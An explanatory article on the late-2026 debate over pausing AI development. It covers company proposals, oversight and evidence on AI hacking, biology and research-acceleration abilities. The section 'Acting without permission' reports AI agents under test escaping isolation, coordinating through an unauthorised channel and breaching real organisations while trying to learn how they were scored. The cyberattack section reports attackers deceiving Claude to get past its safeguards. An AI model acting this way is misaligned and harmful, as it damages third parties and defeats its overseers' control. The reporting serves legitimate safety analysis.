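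The blogger thezvi complained that Amodei hadn't made clear how much of his opposition to a pause depended on China. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still oppose one, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. The blogger found no explanation of why Amodei believed companies could do so, or how he would find out he was wrong in time to stop.

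### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders want limits based on how capable models become. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki did not specify the limits or the milestone. A company that reached a limit before the milestone would have to wait, so a low limit and a demanding milestone could amount to a halt.

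He suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower score means better prediction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gave OpenAI's own scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI associated a more recent score of about 0.76 with models that consistently solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

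An agreed limit on perplexity would be harder to reinterpret than a promise to be careful, but the measure has serious weaknesses. Companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores may not be comparable. Perplexity can also miss improvements from reasoning training done after pretraining, so a company could keep to the limit while its products became much more capable.

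Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people couldn't understand it.

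They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were not asking for a general stop. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that the same essay made a stronger commitment, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. How much that commitment restricts OpenAI depends on who decides whether people are still in control.

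### Isolation and outside oversight

In October 2026, scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an appeal for stricter handling of the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. They wanted developers to begin by isolating these models completely from outside networks and to accept independent oversight. They also proposed a new institution to set safeguards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public.

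The scientists said voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, six large technology companies had signed an agreement with the White House on safety measures, but it had no means of enforcement. The scientists wanted organisations that build or test models with hacking abilities to adopt strict protections immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight.

None of this would prevent a company from training a more capable model. Isolation is meant to contain a model that misbehaves, though it might also slow some projects, particularly those that rely on live internet access. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The two demands are compatible, so their support for isolation doesn't mean they had given up on the stronger one.

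Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He argued that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes and did not show that AI threatened human existence. His disagreement about what the incidents mean doesn't alone show whether he would accept better isolation as good engineering.

### Safety researchers who oppose a slowdown

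Some people in AI safety want developers to keep building more powerful models until the danger is clearer. Some of them think a pause is most useful when researchers have advanced models to study and to help with the research. Others don't want to give up the benefits of AI before they have to.

Nora Belrose and Alex Turner both objected to a pause when Euan McLean interviewed them. They spoke before the incidents of 2026, and their views may have changed since.

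Amodei doesn't belong in this group, even though he opposes a pause, because he has called for slower progress.

### How many safety researchers hold each view?

None of these letters or essays shows how common each view is. People choose whether to sign, and organisers choose whom to approach.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked people at top AI conferences to suppose that someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. Under that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. This shows that serious concern extended well beyond a few campaigners. But the respondents were AI researchers in general, and the figure measures how they rated the risk, not what they wanted done about it. Someone can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and oppose a pause because they expect it to fail or to help a less careful developer.

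McLean did speak to safety experts about slowing down. More of them favoured slowing AI than opposed it when he asked how to prevent a catastrophe, but more criticised calls for a pause than supported one when he asked about the field's mistakes. Neither source gives a representative measure of what safety researchers wanted in late 2026. Safety researchers hold a wide range of positions, and it is unclear whether most of them want a pause.

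### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI paused training twice in three months. The first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little more than two weeks and then released it to a limited group, The Indian Express reported. In September, after a model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later said this second pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so the pause lasted less than a month.

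OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay did not prevent OpenAI from doing further research. OpenAI's decisions show that a leading company can stop for a short time without waiting for its competitors, but not that one would stop for a year, or before anything had gone wrong.

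On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

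Anthropic continued some capabilities research during the delay. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that research and development went on at a smaller scale. The company also postponed the release of some models and the full internal use of an advanced one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that as an experiment, Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a model that "advances the frontier" in research to improve later models.

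Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose much of its lead while its own continuing research and its rivals' work keep dangerous AI from being delayed much.

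The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The shares could have risen for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the announcement as a sacrifice.

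### Can outsiders verify a slowdown?

A company that announces a delay measures it against its own plans. To verify Anthropic's six-week delay, an outsider would need to know when the company was really ready to start and how much computing power and staff time it then put into other capabilities work. Even a truthful company would have trouble proving its claim with a press release.

OpenAI complained of the same problem in its 30 November statement, saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards. It responded by publishing its perplexity scores and asking for shared rules. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* objected that the proposal named no one to verify compliance and set no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI also calculates its scores on internal code, so outsiders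 can't reproduce them.

Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside a company, where he argued they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it followed the practices it claimed. There is some evidence that such access helps. METR, which tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. The finding is more credible because Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted it just before announcing a slowdown.

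But access that depends on an invitation can be limited or withdrawn. thezvi wrote that companies had not given evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposed law would give public agencies the power to block training. Diario TI pointed out that OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role.

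### Would regulation favour the largest companies?

Rules that companies such as Anthropic support might also protect them from competition, because a large company can pay for audits, secure computing facilities and lawyers more easily than a new one. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

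He replied that the rules should exempt companies too small to build frontier models. He pointed to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply some of their requirements only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, Lawfare reported. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them from higher compliance costs. Lawfare suggested judging the rules by what companies experience, not only by the wording of a bill.

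A revenue exemption also works less well for a slowdown than for paperwork requirements. If a small company could train a dangerous model, exempting it would leave a gap, but covering it would add to its costs. The MIRI draft avoids the gap by setting its limits in computing power, regardless of the developer's size. Those limits would restrict the largest companies first, since they do the largest training runs, but would also prevent newcomers from building models to rival the ones those companies already have.

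## How far are current systems from dangerous abilities?

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, The Register reported. He thought the danger might be real one day but was too remote to work on.

That view was reasonable for the systems of 2015, but it is now out of date for at least one ability. By late 2026, AI models could break into weakly defended computer networks on their own, and some had broken into real ones. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. AI models weren't yet running AI research by themselves, but they were probably speeding it up a lot at one leading company.

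For each ability, whether a model succeeds in a test is a separate question from whether it succeeds with its safeguards on, and from whether anyone has been harmed. A model may succeed at a dangerous task when its developers test it without safeguards, but refuse the same request from a customer. Safeguards can fail, and they may not apply to the company's own staff. A model may be able to cause harm long before anyone uses it to do so.

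### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve something hidden there. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

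Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

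A model must be very reliable at each step to finish a long chain of them. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish three times in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and about 98% to finish six times in ten. So a model that usually fails partway may need only a small gain in reliability to finish most of the time.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. Better evidence that the later version had improved comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulation, which involves an attack on industrial equipment. The first version failed to complete it, while The Decoder reported that the later version completed both simulations.

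The simulation was easier than most real targets in some ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker who spent more might get better results.

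On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Either ability would go well beyond attacking an undefended simulation.

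OpenAI made this judgement about its own product, and a frightening classification can attract attention. But this one also gave the company a reason to restrict something it wanted to sell. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. If those refusals hold, customers have a much less dangerous tool than the test results suggest.

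Safeguards have failed before. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers had lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for. Outside security specialists complained that Anthropic published too little detail for them to check the account. If the account is accurate, a model considerably weaker than Mythos Preview contributed to real break-ins with its safeguards on.

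The claim that current systems are far from dangerous is therefore hardest to defend for cyberattacks. It is still uncertain how much damage AI models could do to organisations with good security, and whether defenders will benefit from the same skills as quickly as attackers.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. A model that answers written questions better than a virologist might still be of little use to a beginner whose samples keep dying. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test it with beginners in a laboratory.

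For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

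In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the group without, or about four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

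The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect on the main measure. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard statistical test with about 76 people in each group would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they didn't help the few who were already nearly competent, who may matter most.

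Anthropic's findings about its 2026 models were more alarming. It concluded that they had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, which might do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it still fell short of the higher threshold.

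A model can reach one threshold and miss the other because they require different skills. Scientists have already written a great deal about known weapons, so a model can help by explaining and organising their work. A novel weapon has no established method, so the model would have to contribute original, untested science.

Anthropic's finding is also compatible with the trial, most obviously because the trial used models about a year older. The two also relied on different kinds of evidence. Hong and colleagues counted people who finished physical work, while a company usually has to judge from written tests, expert reviews and partial experiments whether its model *could* help. A cautious company will treat a threshold as reached before anyone has demonstrated the full effect, because waiting for proof would mean releasing the model without protection. So Anthropic's finding doesn't show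 that a 2026 novice would succeed where the 2025 novices failed. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, which would be one of the most useful ways to settle the question.

Both findings describe what models can do when they don't refuse requests. Anthropic and other companies put filters on their public products to block dangerous requests about biology, so an ordinary user should get less help than the test results suggest. Those filters are less useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

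None of this evidence includes an actual attack, which is only mildly reassuring. Biological attacks were very rare before AI, so even if AI had doubled the yearly risk, there would most likely still have been none.

### Working alone on long tasks

A model that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't do much harm without a person guiding it. METR measures this independence with a "time horizon". It gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

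In December 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it might have finished them much faster. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes.

The gap between those two figures shows how gradually the model's performance declined as tasks got longer. Its odds of success were 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks and even on 289-minute tasks. The longer tasks were about 10.7 times the length of the shorter ones, or 3.4 doublings, so each doubling cut the odds by about a third. If the pattern continued, the model would still succeed one time in five at tasks that take a person about 50 hours. That success rate would be useless to an employer but might be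 enough for an attacker who could keep trying. The 50% horizon is therefore convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to the longest task at which a model is dangerous.

The measure no longer works for the most capable models. METR needs many tasks long enough for a model to fail, so that it can find where its success rate falls to 50%. It was already short of such tasks in December, when its upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours. The Decoder reported that this figure was probably noise from limited data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", because it could not distinguish a true figure of 20 hours from one of 100 with those tasks.

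Longer tests would help, but they are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each task. Until METR has longer tests, the lack of higher scores is not evidence that progress has slowed.

### Speeding up AI research

AI research is a less obviously dangerous ability than hacking. The worry is that a model that speeds up the research will bring the next model sooner, and that the next model will speed it up further. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of this loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

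Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's contribution rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

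METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

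In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's staff had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

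The public part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models rose on the index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the comparison included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) said METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because of these newer models.

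| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| The same index with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 | Infobae |

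The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Infobae noted that the period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been slower on messier research work, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

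With public models alone, thezvi wrote, someone could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. Unlike a single jump, a faster rate would keep adding to the gap. With the newer, unreleased models included, a faster rate looks more likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. Much of its reasoning is secret because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Both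 reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

The September and November findings conflict less than they first seem to. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 1). So progress could have doubled without AI alone doubling it. METR's November figures also included models that were just finishing training in September. But a company with private estimates of nearly two would have informed the public better by saying "about two" than "not yet".

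METR criticized the August report for this reason. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position on 10 November, stating in a filing for its stock market debut that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the system card assessed a single model while the filing concerned where the company's research is heading.

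### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers are only one input to progress, so AI must more than double their speed to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, roughly calculated the speedup required.

Cotra starts from the premise that a model's capability depends on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add together. If each supplied half of past progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

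Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Discovering things two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner.

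This would mean that AI lets each researcher do about ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff gave a similar figure of about 12 times in informal polls, but Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort. Cotra's result also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If discovery rose with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling its pace would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9. METR (2026) had guessed in a July note that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times would be enough to double overall progress.

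Even the low figures amount to a large change in how AI companies work. But people were still in charge of the work in October. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. NDTV reported that staff described early signs that this might change soon. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident of that.

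Ordinary safeguards do little here. A company can train its model to refuse to help with a weapon, but it wants the model to help with research, so protection has to come from security, monitoring and limits on how the company uses its own models. Faster research hasn't itself hurt anyone, but it could shorten the time left to deal with the other dangerous abilities.

### Acting without permission

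In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other.

METR's investigation of the incident, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers. It found no sign that hostility to people was the main motive.

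Anthropic also had this problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents and the later ones at OpenAI led to the autumn's pauses and appeals.

These incidents are stronger evidence of propensity than PropensityBench, which used simulated tools, because the agents broke into real systems that nobody had meant to give them as targets. But the agents attacked these systems during tests in which they had been told to hack something, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an agent would start hacking during an unrelated task, such as booking a customer's flight.

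Yann LeCun's explanation that the incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes is partly right. If the isolation had worked, the agents couldn't have reached anyone. Anthropic itself described its tests as misconfigured.

The reply is that a mistake in the isolation explains how the agents could get out, but not why they went on to attack. Most programs do nothing when someone accidentally leaves a network connection open. These agents found the opening and used it for a purpose their developers hadn't approved, and in OpenAI's case large numbers of them did so together. Engineers will keep making configuration errors, and each error is more harmful if the systems they are testing can exploit it. That harm will grow as the systems become more capable.

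LeCun's other claim, that the incidents do not show a threat to human existence, is better supported. OpenAI contained the agents once it discovered them. A break-in that ended within days doesn't disprove Bengio and colleagues' earlier judgement that AI systems couldn't escape human control permanently.

If bad engineering is the main cause, such incidents should become rare as companies fix their test environments. OpenAI had another in September, two months after the first. OpenAI runs a huge number of agents, so one more failure doesn't settle the question, but someone who disagreed with LeCun would have predicted it.

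## Would slowing AI development make it safer?

AI systems are much closer to having dangerous abilities than they were in 2015, which leaves less time for safety work. Slowing development might give researchers more time, but some people who take the danger seriously oppose a slowdown because they think safety researchers couldn't do much with the extra time, or that less careful developers would use it to get ahead.

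### More time at every level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. Part of their case is about what speed does to safety research:

1. Racing makes development faster. Suppose it doubles the speed.
2. Each model then gives way to a better one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study and use models at any given level of capability.
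3. They make less safety progress at every level, so they have made less in total by the time any particular level arrives.
4. If risk grows with capability, developers reach the dangerous levels less prepared.

A company that fears losing the race also has a reason to move its staff, and the AI models that help them, from safety research to making its next model more capable. If racing halved both the time spent at each capability level and the share of labour spent on safety, researchers would do only a quarter as much safety work before each new level. Nobody knows how much safety work is needed, so a developer that races is betting that a little will be enough.

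Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lot of safety research is only useful to a developer that can stop. They use philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to leave that range, but the warning doesn't help if competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but it might not have done so in a closer race.

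Some dangers call for laws and treaties rather than safety research. For example, someone could misuse a perfectly aligned AI, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Those laws and treaties take time to negotiate, however good the models are. Protecting AI companies against theft also takes time. Most estimates in 2025 put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get them to level four or five.

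All this supports a slower pace, other things being equal. It doesn't show how slow development would need to be, and opponents of a slowdown mostly deny that other things would be equal.

### An invented example

Made-up numbers help show where people disagree. Suppose safety researchers need 72 units of progress before AI reaches a dangerous level, which is 24 months away at the current pace. Each month of work yields 1 unit, however good the models are. Studying better models as they appear yields another 24 units in total by the time AI reaches that level.

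| Case | Dangerous level arrives | Units from time | Units from better models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the current pace | Month 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Everyone goes at half the pace | Month 48 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| The leader halves its pace, but a rival 8 months behind doesn't slow | Month 32 | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Everyone goes at half the pace, but all 48 units come from better models | Month 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

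At the current pace, researchers are 24 units short, and halving the pace makes up exactly that shortfall. But the rival reaches the dangerous level after 32 months (8 + 24), when researchers are still 16 units short. If all of the researchers' progress came from studying better models, slowing down would not reduce the shortfall, because they would learn the same amount from each improvement and wait longer for it.

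The total of 56 also assumes that safety researchers can study the rival's models. If they could study only the leader's, they would have seen two-thirds of the path by month 32 and gained 16 units from it instead of 24. Their total would be 48, the same as if the leader had never slowed. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so outsiders can study them. But a government might stop this once the models became dangerous enough.

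### Does safety research need better models?

People who fear AI but oppose a pause usually believe that alignment research can't make much progress without more capable models, according to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an online essay from August 2023. They have two main reasons. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, so researchers want to test it on models that are almost capable enough to be dangerous. Capable models can also do some of the research. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies partly on future AI to help people supervise other AI, and in 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

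*Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, an online essay by someone with a PhD in the field, argues that if AI research stopped, alignment researchers would have to prepare for every conceivable kind of AI, which is impossible. For example, someone working on alignment in the 1990s wouldn't have focused on language models. One reader replied that early work, including the 2016 paper on accidents, had made real progress before today's models existed.

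The events of 2026 support both arguments. The cleaning robot in the 2016 paper and the agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the same problem, a system that games its measure of success. Researchers understood this problem long before any model could cause it on this scale, but they couldn't have observed hundreds of agents coordinating an attack until such agents existed.

Having capable models doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them for safety. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team behind its automated researcher plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised.

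Even if safety research depends on better models, slowing could still help. The last row of the table assumes that researchers learn all they can from a model, however briefly they have it. If they need time with each model, a slower pace would let them learn more from it. If having each model for twice as long let them learn 50% more, the 48 units would become 72, and slowing would help as much as it did when half the progress came from time alone.

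The objection works better against slowing *too early*. If safety work is most productive just before the danger arrives, developers might do better to save their slowdown until then, but they would have to recognise the moment and be able to stop. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* agreed that developers should probably stop if they approached dangerous capabilities without knowing enough about safety. But it argued that this was a long way off because language models would never become effective agents, and expressed doubt that any of them would manage to install the 3D program Blender and make a sphere. Models can now take over simulated company networks by themselves, so the essay's condition for a pause is much closer to being met than it predicted.

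How much of safety progress comes from newer models is still largely a matter of judgement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from assumptions without measuring it, and the two online essays contain no measurements of it either. We therefore can't tell from these arguments whether the real world is more like the second row of the table or the last one.

### Careful developers might stop first

Another objection, which Scott Alexander raised and Grace listed in her AI Impacts essay, is that criticism of AI development mostly discourages the developers friendliest to safety, so the reckless ones would build dangerous AI first. This objection holds only if some developers are much more careful than others and the slowdown is voluntary.

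In the invented example, suppose one company halves its pace while a competitor 2 months behind continues at full speed. The dangerous level arrives in month 26, and researchers reach 50 units at best, only 2 more than if nobody had slowed. The company that slowed also gives up its chance to decide how the most capable models are trained and used. Real American companies are about this close together, so a long slowdown by one of them would probably achieve little directly.

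The best reply is that this is a reason to make the rules binding. Amodei's proposed law and the MIRI draft would apply to careful and reckless developers alike. A company that slows down alone might still help bring about such rules by showing that it is willing to accept the disadvantage.

Grace also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to hold back a valuable technology. Hardly anyone clones humans or edits their genes, even though a country might gain an advantage by doing so and no treaty binds every country. China imprisoned a man for editing babies' genes. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because most people already found human cloning repugnant and no large industry depended on it. AI companies have paying customers and investors who expect better models.

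### Would China catch up?

A law could bind every American company but no Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours reported that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that every month counted because America was only six to nine months ahead of China. This argument rules out a slowdown only if China is close behind and would keep up its pace if America slowed.

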